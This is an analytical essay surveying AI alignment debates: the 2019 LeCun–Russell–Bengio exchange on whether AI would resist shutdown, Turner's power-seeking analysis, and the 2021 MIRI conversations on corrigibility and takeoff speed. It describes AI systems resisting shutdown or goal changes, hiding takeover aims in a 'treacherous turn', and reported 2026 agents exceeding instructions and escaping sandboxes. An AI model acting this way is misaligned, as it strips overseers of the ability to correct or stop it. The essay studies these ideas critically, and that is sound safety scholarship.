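Yudkowsky repeated parts of his case in 2022, including the claim that corrigibility runs counter to capable planning. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that draws on a draft of the online material for his 2025 book, presents corrigibility as one reason for MIRI's confidence that alignment is difficult. Christiano's later answers also often came in conversation. In spring 2021, he invited questions about his work in *AMA*, an open session on the Alignment Forum that drew 144 comments. One person asked who his best critic was and what that critic had been right about.

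One reviewer wrote that Zhu's FAQ was the first thing that made Christiano's agenda understandable as a whole, and a major reason they later went to work on it. Zhu admitted in the FAQ to still being confused about part of the theory.

By December 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed him, Christiano had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center. Later posts that link to Zhu's FAQ suggest that interest in amplification under that name had faded. Two long guides to amplification came out in 2020, but the linking posts from 2023 and 2024 are about clear writing, a fundraiser and Zhu's views on religion. This is weak evidence, since researchers can develop an idea without linking to an old introduction, so the programme's state in 2025 and 2026 is uncertain. The broader idea of using AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones continued under the name "scalable oversight".

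## The 2019 Facebook exchange on whether AI would resist shutdown

In September 2019, several well-known AI researchers argued on Facebook about whether a capable machine would resist shutdown even if nobody had given it the goal of surviving. They were debating one of the basic reasons for worrying about AI, whereas Christiano and his critics agreed that advanced AI could be dangerous and argued about what to do.

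The argument began on 26 September beneath a post by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. The post linked to *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a short Scientific American article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. The main critic was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, mediated. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, copied much of the thread to the Alignment Forum and LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

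### Drives and goals

LeCun and Zador argued in the article that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution. Intelligence helped our ancestors survive and gain status, as horns help other animals, but neither creates a wish for power. Female Asian elephants are intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct.

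This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically brings ambition, but it doesn't rule out other reasons for a machine to protect itself. In the first comment in Pace's copy, Elliot Olds gave one such reason, instrumental convergence, using the example of a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. He added that LeCun had often written about AI risk without ever addressing this point.

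Russell then gave a version with coffee, using a Markov decision process, which is a mathematical model of the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, where each action may lead and what reward it brings. The agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the agent off before it succeeds, and the agent has a button that switches off the person.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will intervene. If the agent leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 0.99. If it presses the button first, its expected reward is 1, so pressing is optimal, and would be even if the chance were one in a million. Russell stressed that the agent doesn't need hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct to reach this result.

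### Whether people would forget the brakes

LeCun replied only after Bengio asked him to. He said he understood the argument, but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people could design superintelligent machines but would still give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared the argument to a warning that cars without brakes would kill people. He was also annoyed that Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained all this to LeCun "in very simple terms".

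He gave five more specific answers. Once the coffee has arrived, the machine has no reason to protect itself. Competent developers would build safeguards into the objective from the start, and would make sure they could add more when something unexpected went wrong. Even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable. People could also build a second machine just to disable the first, and he thought the second would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

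In Russell's example, the safeguard is easy to add. If pressing the button carries a penalty of 10, pressing is worth −9 and leaving the person alone is still worth 0.99, so the agent will leave the person alone.

Zador doubted that killing people would be the robot's best plan. He argued that people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore these dangers would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he had only described what was optimal in the process he had defined, and that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

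Zador's force field shows why the penalty may not be enough. If the agent can build one without a penalty, it will, because it then gets the full reward of 1 without touching the person. Developers can add a penalty for force fields too, but they still have to anticipate every other method the agent might find. Richard Mallah, another participant, wrote that there were too many such caveats to add one by one, and that companies would be under pressure to sell AI systems before making them safe enough.

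Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. Russell said people did it all the time, because the standard way to build AI was to give a system a fixed objective and improve its ability to achieve it. He wanted systems to be uncertain about what people valued and to avoid interfering with anything whose value was unclear.

The most thoughtful defence of LeCun came a month later in a LessWrong post, *Fetch The Coffee!* (2019). It distinguishes a simple machine built only to carry coffee from a general servant that can follow almost any instruction. The servant has to work out that the person wants liquid coffee, soon, in a cup, and that downloading a picture of coffee will not do. The post raises the question of why a system that gets all this right would conclude that killing somebody on the way is acceptable. Perhaps the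 understanding that makes the system useful also provides some safeguards.

One reply was that a system can understand a request perfectly and still have the wrong objective. A servant rewarded for satisfying requests might bring the coffee exactly as its owner likes it while secretly using the basement to breed creatures that make very easy requests. The author agreed that the danger depended on the servant's underlying objective, but thought this made the case much less obvious than Russell had suggested. That seems fair. The coffee example is simple because its agent is simple, and the frightening version needs assumptions about a much more complicated agent.

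### Correcting mistakes in time

LeCun cited Facebook, his employer, as evidence that people can correct bad objectives. He wrote that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because competent engineers had still given the wrong objective to a platform that reached billions of people. LeCun saw nothing unusual in this, since bad side effects had appeared and the company had dealt with them.

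They also disagreed about whether a threat to humanity could arise by accident. LeCun wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. In his view, fossil fuel companies pursued a fixed objective, profit, and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them.

Bengio summarised the argument so far as a series of claims and replies. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. The figure was Bengio's guess about their views, and nobody else in the copied thread put a number on the chance of success. Zador agreed with much of the summary and LeCun corrected other parts of it, but neither said whether the figure was about right. It is therefore unclear whether the two sides disagreed mainly about how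 much risk is tolerable or about how large the risk was, which LeCun may have thought far smaller.

Near the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict every effect of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it and must do so when harm appears. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could change.

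The coffee argument applies to changing an objective as well as to shutdown. A machine will usually achieve less of its present objective if people give it a new one, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bengio came close to this when he suggested that future systems might foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun replied that people could build equally powerful systems to set those objectives, much as one network in a generative adversarial pair judges the other's output. Bengio objected that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed judge eventually produces only one kind of output.

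Bengio also worried that even if careful developers could build safe systems, one person greedy for power might release a dangerous one. In the last comment that Pace copied, he wrote that more powerful agents can more easily exploit a badly chosen objective and do more damage when they do, which leaves less time to react. LeCun's examples of successful correction come from cases where people had time to react, so they don't address this concern.

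Some LessWrong readers thought the two sides differed mainly in their approach to research. One thought LeCun expected engineers to notice problems and fix them by tinkering, while Russell wanted a theory beforehand that would prevent the worst problems. Tinkering has worked well in AI research, but that is weak evidence that it would work for a problem where the first serious failure might leave no chance to recover.

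### Turner's review and the arithmetic of staying on

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, had spent that summer trying to prove that instrumental convergence was real. He later assessed Pace's copy of the debate for LessWrong's annual review of posts. Rob Bensinger, who nominated it, thought it might help newcomers see where leading researchers stood, but Turner thought it might disorient them. Turner called the debate historically important but "really, really confused", and didn't think anyone had significantly changed their mind.

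Turner thought the participants were arguing about the wrong thing. Russell had shown that resistance is optimal for one objective, and LeCun had answered that developers could choose another. Neither point shows how common the problem is. Turner thought they should have fixed a task environment and a set of beliefs about which objectives the agent might have, then asked how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that an agent would learn to seek it.

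A toy case shows how such a calculation works. An agent can shut down, which leads to one end state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Each of the four end states gets a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. They are then equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal three times in four:

P(staying on is optimal) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

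If an agent that stays on can reach 99 end states, the figure is 99 per cent. Staying on gives the agent more options, so the best option is more likely to be among them, even though the agent has no particular attachment to staying on.

Developers do not choose rewards at random, and Turner agreed that LeCun and Zador's article had a point here. If the rewards in the toy case lie between 0 and 1, adding 1 to the reward for shutting down always makes shutdown optimal, but the agent will then shut down at once and do no work. Developers want a system that works until they tell it to stop and then stops without resisting, and it is much harder to write a reward for that.

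A more serious objection is that the calculation describes an agent that makes the best possible choice for a given reward, but training a system on a reward doesn't reliably produce such an agent. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and the resulting system may not be trying to maximise reward. Turner now makes this objection himself. The version of the review on his website opens by warning that it treats rewards as specifying goals, which he considers a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of AI. He compares reward to a setting that controls how much each training example changes the system.

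LeCun had written something similar in the thread. He said that developers trained the systems of the time in advance, and that the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. He concluded that these systems could not spontaneously deviate from their original behaviour, but this doesn't follow. A system may learn in training to avoid interruptions because doing so helps it finish tasks, and then keep the habit afterwards. The toy calculation can't show how likely this is.

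Turner also softened one of his criticisms, though only in a comment. His review had mocked LeCun's remark that subgoals must be weak drives because orangutans don't seek to dominate. When a reader asked what was wrong with the remark, Turner said LeCun was overselling the evidence, but added that he himself would no longer pick it out "for such strong ridicule". He wrote that if some fairly intelligent animals don't seek power, it is reasonable to ask why AI systems should resemble humans more than orangutans.

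### What the copies kept and lost

Anyone could read the Facebook thread without an account, but it was under a link to a magazine article, where few people would have found it later. One LessWrong reviewer called Facebook a terrible format for a public debate and said they would never have seen this one without the copy. The copy's page now lists nearly forty posts and comments that link to it, dated from October 2019 to January 2023, including some duplicates.

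Pace corrected typos, improved the formatting and offered to make changes for anyone he had quoted, but his copy is incomplete. The French site Parlons Futur published another selection, *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, which includes two exchanges missing from Pace's. In one, LeCun explains why he thinks physics limits a superintelligent machine. He argues that heat restricts how much computing power fits into a given space, so a more intelligent machine has to be larger and use more energy, which makes it easier to attack. Pace's copy includes LeCun's conclusion but omits most of this reasoning.

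The French version also has gaps. It leaves out Rossi's comment but keeps Russell's reply, which begins by quoting her question, so a reader could easily think LeCun had asked it. LeCun later shared Pace's copy on Facebook, where Bensinger and Zador continued the argument in another thread. Turner had checked the debate claim by claim in an online document, but the document disappeared after he lost access to his university account in 2022.

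### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

LeCun and Bengio reportedly argued on Facebook again in 2026, but what they wrote is unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether they raised the same points. Their statements elsewhere suggest that LeCun's position has changed little and that Bengio's has moved much closer to Russell's.

LeCun still relies on objectives that developers build in. In a TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, he proposes hard-wiring them so that a system cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails, and says that Bengio and Hinton cannot imagine how to make such systems safe. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a LessWrong reply to his technical plans, argues that nobody knows how to write the built-in objective and that a system that followed his outline would probably try to escape human control. The dispute is still about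 safeguards, as it was in 2019, but LeCun's design is now more detailed.

Bengio no longer sounds like a mediator. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, he writes that AI systems have shown deceptive and self-preserving behaviour more often as they have got better at reasoning and planning. He wants to build systems that predict what is true without hidden goals. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he could have explained this idea better.

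At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, LeCun said that human-level AI was still years away, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026). He was still unworried that October, according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. By then there had been several incidents involving rogue AI agents. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run such agents. If he is right, better engineering could have prevented the incidents, although capable developers had built those sandboxes. In 2019 LeCun had accepted that safeguards in a machine's objective might fail, though he thought it unlikely, and had counted on other defences to prevent a catastrophe.

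## The 2021 MIRI conversations: how hard alignment is

LeCun expected ordinary engineering to keep advanced AI safe. In autumn 2021, Yudkowsky argued with researchers who were far more worried than LeCun but still thought alignment might be easier than Yudkowsky believed. His main opponent was Richard Ngo. They spent much of their time discussing a machine that might only ever prove theorems, because it was Ngo's clearest example of an AI that could be both brilliant and harmless.

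They chatted on Discord, a chat service, in channels MIRI opened for this, and Soares moderated. The chats ran from September to November 2021, and MIRI released the logs between that November and early 2022. Ajeya Cotra, Beth Barnes, Holden Karnofsky, Carl Shulman, Jaan Tallinn, Rob Bensinger, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah also took part. Some of the logs are mainly about how fast AI will advance.

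### What the logs contain

According to the introduction to the first log, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the record of the channels is complete. The editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks and links, and removed only the names of people who did not want to appear. They also moved some messages to put replies closer to the questions.

Between sessions, Ngo and Soares wrote notes in shared documents, and Yudkowsky commented on Ngo's notes phrase by phrase. The editors added these notes and comments to the chat logs, placing each comment near the passage it concerns. They used different colours for the main speakers' chat, other people's chat, the documents and the comments.

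Some of the comments date from weeks later and change how earlier passages should be read. On 14 September Yudkowsky wrote that he expected AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as broadly capable as a person) to kill everyone before companies sold self-driving cars. In November he added a note that this was incautious, and that he would only guess it very tentatively or not be surprised by it. In another late note he warned that he seems to dodge Ngo's questions early on, having arrived with his own points to make.

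### Why the AI would have to be powerful

Yudkowsky's case starts from the need for a pivotal act, in which the first developers of AGI use it to prevent anyone else from building a system that kills everyone. He expected that, at best, only a few organisations would have dangerous AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people would be able to build such a system. He argued that a pivotal act must take more than human intelligence, because he knew of nothing people could do now that would be enough.

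His usual example is an AI that builds microscopic self-copying machines and uses them only to melt every GPU, the kind of chip developers use to train AI. He doesn't propose doing this. He chose the example because it is about as powerful and as politically unacceptable as the act he has in mind, which he did not name but thinks would be easier to carry out safely.

Ngo suggested milder acts. An AI might do alignment research faster than people, or monitor AI projects so well that the United States and China could work together without fearing a secret race. It might help produce strong enough evidence of danger to make world leaders slow down. Yudkowsky replied that governments would never accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that persuasion on that scale would be superhuman manipulation, one of the worst abilities to try to make safe. Ngo thought the framing "builds in doom by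 default", but he agreed to work within it. He felt he had more to contribute on how minds work than on geopolitics.

So the first premise got little testing. Yudkowsky asserted the window of three months to two years without deriving it, and he claimed that people can do nothing sufficient today because he hadn't found anything. One of the few visible changes of mind in the logs came when Shulman pressed him on politics. Commenting on a document that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed later that month, Shulman pointed out that all the most advanced chips come from one supply chain. Yudkowsky said this had moved him somewhat, and that controlling AI chips might take only as much cooperation as the First World War, not the Second. He and Shulman agreed that if the key maker of chip-printing machines and its suppliers vanished, the world would probably fail to replace them in two years but succeed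 in ten. Replacing them would therefore probably take longer than the whole window in Yudkowsky's argument. Existing chips would still be a problem, but the politics deserved more debate than it got.

### Plans that work around obstacles

The next premise is that a pivotal act requires consequentialism in Yudkowsky's sense, a search for plans whose outcomes score highly. Yudkowsky thought it important that such a search needs no feelings or wishes. He asked people to imagine a broken time machine with no mind, whose outputs always happen to lead to more paperclips. If killing the operators leads to more paperclips, the machine's outputs may kill them. Such a plan is dangerous because it works, however the machine arrives at it.

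Ngo compared planning with vision. The part of the brain that recognises objects doesn't seem to search for high-scoring outcomes, so perhaps a planner could choose plans without such a search too. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for water that isn't wet, since a plan is a route to an outcome. He added that we shouldn't expect to find the search in one place. When a cat misses a mouse, many small parts of its brain change a little. None of those parts need contain a search, but together the changes make the cat better at catching mice.

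Ngo then described a system that writes plans for hypothetical situations and doesn't care whether anyone carries them out. In his terms, it reasons about consequences without being a consequentialist. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was possible and might be somewhat safer. But he argued that somebody could give it the real world as its hypothetical situation, and it would then produce dangerous plans even though nothing inside it had changed. He also doubted that training on hypothetical problems would reliably produce a system that cared only about them.

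Ngo asked whether training could at least make a system spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that if the system can design nanomachines, 1 per cent is enough to kill its operators. That is convincing for a system so far beyond people, but Ngo was thinking of the first systems slightly above human level, which might not get far with 1 per cent.

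Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect capable systems to plan coherently. Suppose a trader pays five apples for something on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday and then swaps the oranges for four apples. A trader who keeps doing this loses one apple each round and eventually has too few to buy anything. Training that rewards results tends to remove such habits. He argued that the resulting system acts more and more as if it multiplied the value of each outcome by its probability and chose the plan with the highest total, which is the rule of expected utility.

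This is a real argument, but it omits Soares's caveat that the theorems about coherent choice don't specify what a coherent system will aim for. Yudkowsky also objected whenever Ngo summarized his "by default" as "must". He thought that developers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5, but his claim was about what they would build first, in a hurry and without the textbook.

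### The laser and the off switch

In notes from 12 September, Soares tried to explain why a system of this kind would resist correction. Suppose a plan for getting rich from a startup works almost every time anyone follows it. Since markets and competitors differ, the plan must contain ways to notice trouble and get back on course. It might include very good methods for finding and exploiting a competitor's weak points. All of this would be true no matter who wrote the plan, even if the writer had no goals.

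Soares compared such a plan to a laser, which Yudkowsky called a "GOOD ANALOGY". To hit a small, distant target, the beam has to refocus through fog and change direction around mirrors. Shutting the AI down would scatter the beam like fog, and changing its goal would deflect it like a mirror. Developers therefore want a plan that overcomes every disturbance except people's attempts to stop or redirect it.

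The analogy shows why correction would count as an obstacle, but not how hard it is to make an exception for it. A taxi driver finds a way round roadworks and still pulls over when the passenger asks. Yudkowsky would probably answer that a driver is a weak planner with many motives besides arriving. He relied mainly on experience to argue that the exception is hard to make. People at workshops had spent days proposing systems that would allow a shutdown without trying to cause one, and he said every proposal failed. The chat doesn't include the details of those failures, so anyone who has read only the log has to take his word for them.

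Soares guessed that Ngo might accept most of this and still doubt that saving the world would take a laser. On that view, recent progress had come from systems that seemed to combine huge numbers of shallow patterns, and more of the same might be enough. Soares admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him, but he still expected a sharp change before AI could save or destroy the world. He was putting almost no effort into aligning the systems that would come before that change.

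### Red cars, blue cars and theorems

Yudkowsky used the example of driving to explain why dangerous abilities would come along with useful ones. A system that learns to drive red cars well can also drive blue cars, because nearly everything it has learned applies to both. Developers could perhaps train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they could not easily make a system that drives red cars well and is unable to drive blue ones. He thought designing nanomachines and manipulating people had more in common than outsiders realised.

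The example is clear partly because everyone already knows that red and blue cars are alike, whereas Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about whether science and taking over the world are. Yudkowsky argued that they are alike because human brains got better at chipping stone tools and outwitting rivals, and the same brains later built nuclear power stations. Ngo replied that our ancestors had to survive and compete every day, and that each generation had to learn nearly everything again because genes carry so little knowledge. An AI that developers train on mathematics faces neither pressure. He also saw a bias on the other side, since people who don't know how human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky granted that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any mind able to see could also hear.

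They were surprisingly close on theorem-proving itself. Ngo thought an AI could go far beyond human mathematicians without having goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky said this was consistent with his model, since a system might do it with a vast memory for shallow patterns, guided by a separate search program like the one in the game-playing system AlphaZero. He said that if a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would immediately make that approach the main line of research. In the written discussion, he said he was fine with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, before the world ended.

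He denied that alignment research resembles theorem-proving. He and Ngo found three differences between mathematics and science. A computer can check a proof, while people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world, and may have to plan experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences. A system that only studied data from a particle collider that others had built and run would fall somewhere in between, but he knew of no pivotal act it could perform.

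Ngo thought these were matters of degree. An AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might reason well in the short term but lose track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky recalled a language model that had trained on about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and then coped with about 4,000. A hundredfold extension would not have surprised him, and would have surprised Ngo only a little. If AIs can extend that far beyond their training, giving them only short training tasks is a weak way to limit how long they can stay focused on a task.

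By 2026 AI systems had proved new results in research mathematics. This supports Ngo's view that such work doesn't require a system able to take over the world, but it does little to settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky, who had also allowed for that possibility.

The rogue agents of 2026 are more relevant to the link between intelligence and agency. Agents that exceeded their instructions to finish a task worked around obstacles that people had put there, much as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. But developers train general-purpose models to use tools and complete long tasks as well as to do mathematics, so the incidents can't show how a system trained only on mathematics, as Ngo proposed, would behave. The incidents also gave people a chance to study misbehaviour in systems that were not yet able to take over, and Ngo's hopes depend on a period like that. Yudkowsky could reply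 that the useful systems turned out to be the agentic ones.

### When they argued about how to argue

At the start of the second session, on 8 September, Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to teach consequentialism in conversation. When he talked someone out of one perpetual motion machine, they came back with a more complicated one. He retold Richard Feynman's story about students who could recite a rule about light reflecting off "a medium with an index" but didn't realise that it applied to water. He thought people needed homework exercises, but he hadn't worked out which ones. Ngo offered to stop objecting for a while and just learn.

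This may describe a hard idea fairly, but it isn't evidence for the idea. A commenter on the next log wrote that hearing this again and again must be extremely frustrating, and praised Ngo's patience. On the EA Forum, another reader asked what "consequentialist" meant here, and a reply traced Yudkowsky's use of the word to a 2007 post.

In the third session, on 14 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how reliable big abstractions are. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had trusted the idea of self-improvement too much in 2008 and was now doing the same with consequentialism. Yudkowsky answered that his old argument had been correct but about the wrong subject, since AI had become powerful in a more boring way first. Ngo said that such an argument still fails if it depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else will matter first. Yudkowsky replied "Sure" and added that people should learn to state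 such assumptions explicitly.

Ngo then asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky said that if a regulation stops someone from making money, the theory predicts that they will look for a way around it. Ngo objected that any theory can fit what people already know. He considered probability theory a better case, because it had led to the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent random quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by that standard he could count every useful algorithm based on expected utility as a success of the theory, but he thought that would be too easy. He said that people had only two main examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and had already seen how both turned out.

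Soares remarked that Yudkowsky and Ngo seemed to be going in a circle. The two continued in public comments, some of which Bensinger quoted at the start of *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last log in the series. Yudkowsky compared Ngo to someone who asks Newton to prove that calculus is powerful, when the useful question is whether it describes the planets. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether Yudkowsky's abstraction was a precise concept or only a suggestive metaphor, and that asking for predictions was his second choice because Yudkowsky had found the abstraction so hard to explain.

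Ngo had good reason to ask for advance predictions, because Yudkowsky's conclusion was very strong and the predictions he offered also followed from common sense. But Yudkowsky had a fair complaint too. Ngo had recommended an essay by Christiano on gradual progress, and Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had demanded advance predictions there as well.

### Whether there is a half-capable stage

Ngo set out his case in a document on 25 September. AI had mastered chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and predicting protein shapes with much narrower systems than people had expected. He thought this would continue until AI was better than people at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of science. He saw no sharp line between memorising patterns and general intelligence. In his view, a system that memorises more and more patterns from the real world has to start understanding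 how they fit together, and so gradually builds a model of the world. He admitted he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models appeared, which makes their success weaker support for his theory.

The obvious counterexample is the huge gap between chimpanzees and people. Ngo thought this gap had not required a big change in how brains work, because the two species have such similar brains and split so recently. He thought chimpanzees had general intelligence but lacked a range of small adaptations and a culture that could pass on what individuals learned. AI systems learn from human culture from the beginning, so they shouldn't get a similar sudden boost later.

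Barnes doubted part of this, because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science are. Shulman suggested that sudden gains could also come from making fewer errors in long chains of reasoning. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. If the chance of error falls to 0.1 per cent, the chain succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. So a steady improvement in reliability can quickly make long tasks possible, even without a new kind of thinking.

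Yudkowsky said he had a more detailed picture than Ngo of what GPT-like systems lacked, but he would not describe it in public because that might help someone build AGI. This is a respectable reason, but it leaves readers unable to judge the picture. Ngo asked how they could make progress without revealing anything dangerous.

Soares had already put the disagreement more simply. In his summary, Ngo expected, or at least hoped for, a long stage between shallow pattern-matchers and dangerous planners, in which people could practise alignment and perhaps prevent disaster. Yudkowsky did not expect people to pass through such a stage slowly, but said his model allowed it. When asked what he thought AI could not do before the world ended, he gave the example of making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and putting them on a plate. He thought this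 would require inventing a field of engineering without detailed simulations that take little compute. A safe system might eventually be able to do it, but a laser-like one would do it first.

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, read these sessions and proposed the image of a pit. He and Yudkowsky developed it into a slide, an edge and a fall. On the slide, AI improves as developers add computing power. Past the edge, it can improve all the way to superintelligence. Yudkowsky was confident that a system well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would be past the edge unless developers had made it corrigible, but he was much less sure how far below that level the edge might be. Tallinn thought the edge could not be infinitely sharp, since evolution had left humans very close to it.

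He also asked what the start of a treacherous turn would look like, when an AI hides its aims until it can win. Yudkowsky described a first phase in which the system plots openly because it hasn't yet realised that it should hide this. He thought it more likely than not that the AI would want to take over before it wanted to conceal that aim. The plotting would then seem to stop, and the operators would congratulate themselves on having fixed the problem. The AI would wait, improving its chances from 90 per cent to 99 and beyond, until further delay would do it more harm than good, and people might notice nothing until they died.

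On this account, misbehaviour is a warning sign but its disappearance may be a worse one, so the account is hard to test by watching behaviour alone. Yudkowsky thought a record of the system's reasoning could show the change, if developers could read it. Tallinn wanted the main debate to cover this, but Yudkowsky pointed out that Ngo would have to disagree with him about it.

### Why correction might not generalise

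Shah and Yudkowsky talked on 6 and 7 November. Shah accepted that plans with a very large effect require consequentialist reasoning, and that people would build systems that make such plans. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he thought partial safeguards might work up to the level needed for a pivotal act, and training might give a system good enough aims without much extra effort. He also expected some coordination against the riskiest projects.

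Yudkowsky asked for concrete examples of AI helping with alignment. Shah suggested assistants that label the parts of a neural network, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make it behave badly. Yudkowsky thought such tools might give people better evidence that a system was planning to kill them, but no way to make it stop. Shah replied that developers could train the system on those inputs, but he didn't think this was the main source of their disagreement.

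Shah and Yudkowsky came closer to identifying their disagreement by discussing a training example. An AI replies to emails and posts, and people rate the replies. It is too weak to fool the raters or do serious harm, so the ratings are fairly reliable. Shah thought the good behaviour might carry over to much more powerful systems, and he saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure. Yudkowsky thought failure much more likely. He argued that designing nanomachines is very different from answering emails, and that developers can't collect ratings for it because the first lethal design would kill everyone. He expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail."

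Shah used the car example against Yudkowsky, arguing that he would rightly laugh at anyone who said that training on blue cars guarantees bad driving in red ones. So if planning carries over to new situations, Yudkowsky had to explain why accepting correction would not. Yudkowsky pointed to the laser and to MIRI's failed attempts to combine correction with coherent planning. He also cited evolution as a warning. Natural selection rewarded only passing on genes, and it produced people who can travel to the Moon but have no built-in desire to maximise their descendants. This shows that abilities can carry over when the original aim doesn't, though it is one case, and nobody was choosing the training examples.

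Shah offered CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) as a counterexample. A CIRL system tries to achieve what a person wants without knowing what that is, and treats the person's behaviour as evidence. Suppose it assigns an action a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. The expected value is 6 − 8 = −2, so it will stop without resistance. If later evidence raises the chance of the good outcome to 90 per cent, the expected value becomes 9 − 2 = 7. If the system also estimates that an objection would give it no new information, it will go ahead even if the person objects.

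That is fine if the system has learned correctly. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knows how to set up a system that does, and Soares added that corrigibility is for surviving this kind of mistake. Shah then realised that they had been using the word differently. He had meant behaviour that helps an AI find out what people want, while Yudkowsky, who had introduced the term, meant behaviour that saves people when the AI has got that wrong. Shah agreed that CIRL doesn't provide the second kind, and said the distinction was new to him.

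He still thought CIRL showed that asking questions and avoiding irreversible actions could be part of a laser-like plan. This time Ngo sided with Yudkowsky. He pointed out that a StarCraft program also sends out scouts and acts cautiously while it is unsure how to win, and nobody would say that this brings it closer to human values. Shah asked Yudkowsky whether a much cleverer version of either of them would be unable to write a plan for helping an alien civilisation that left the aliens free to correct it. Shah found that hard to believe, but couldn't see how Yudkowsky's view avoided that conclusion.

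## The 2021 MIRI conversations: how fast AI will advance

Ngo's hopes depended on a long stage in which AI is useful but can't yet take over. Paul Christiano expected such a stage, and thought AI would transform the economy during it. Yudkowsky thought life might go on much as usual until an AI killed everyone. They argued about this in the same Discord channels in autumn 2021. Carl Shulman also took part, as did Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasts at Open Philanthropy.

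Christiano had made his case in a 2018 article, "Takeoff Speeds". In the first log, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky spent nearly five hours on 14 September writing objections to the article as he read it, and Christiano then argued with him until after midnight. Yudkowsky admitted at the end of his notes that he was tired and no longer had the energy for calm arguments. Some of his objections concerned the article's manner, which he compared to a filibuster, but others concerned its central claim.

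### Four years or one

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, while Christiano put growth at the time at 3 to 4 per cent, a rate at which output takes about 20 years to double.

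Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5 per cent until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", partly because he thought government regulation would limit what AI could change. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote, but then needed years to get permission to sell it. He thought rules also accounted for most of the cost of aeroplanes and houses, so a cleverer designer would change little. Christiano answered that AI could still improve factories, robots, solar panels and mining equipment, and that at least one country would probably build them.

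So the definition partly measures how quickly governments and companies let AI into the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out another difficulty, which is that a takeoff can be fast by Christiano's definition even if AI grows at a constant rate. Suppose AI produces 1 per cent of world output and its output quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. If total output starts at 100, it goes to 106, 121, 172 and then 367. It more than doubles in the last year after growing by less than 80 per cent in the four years before, so the takeoff counts as fast.

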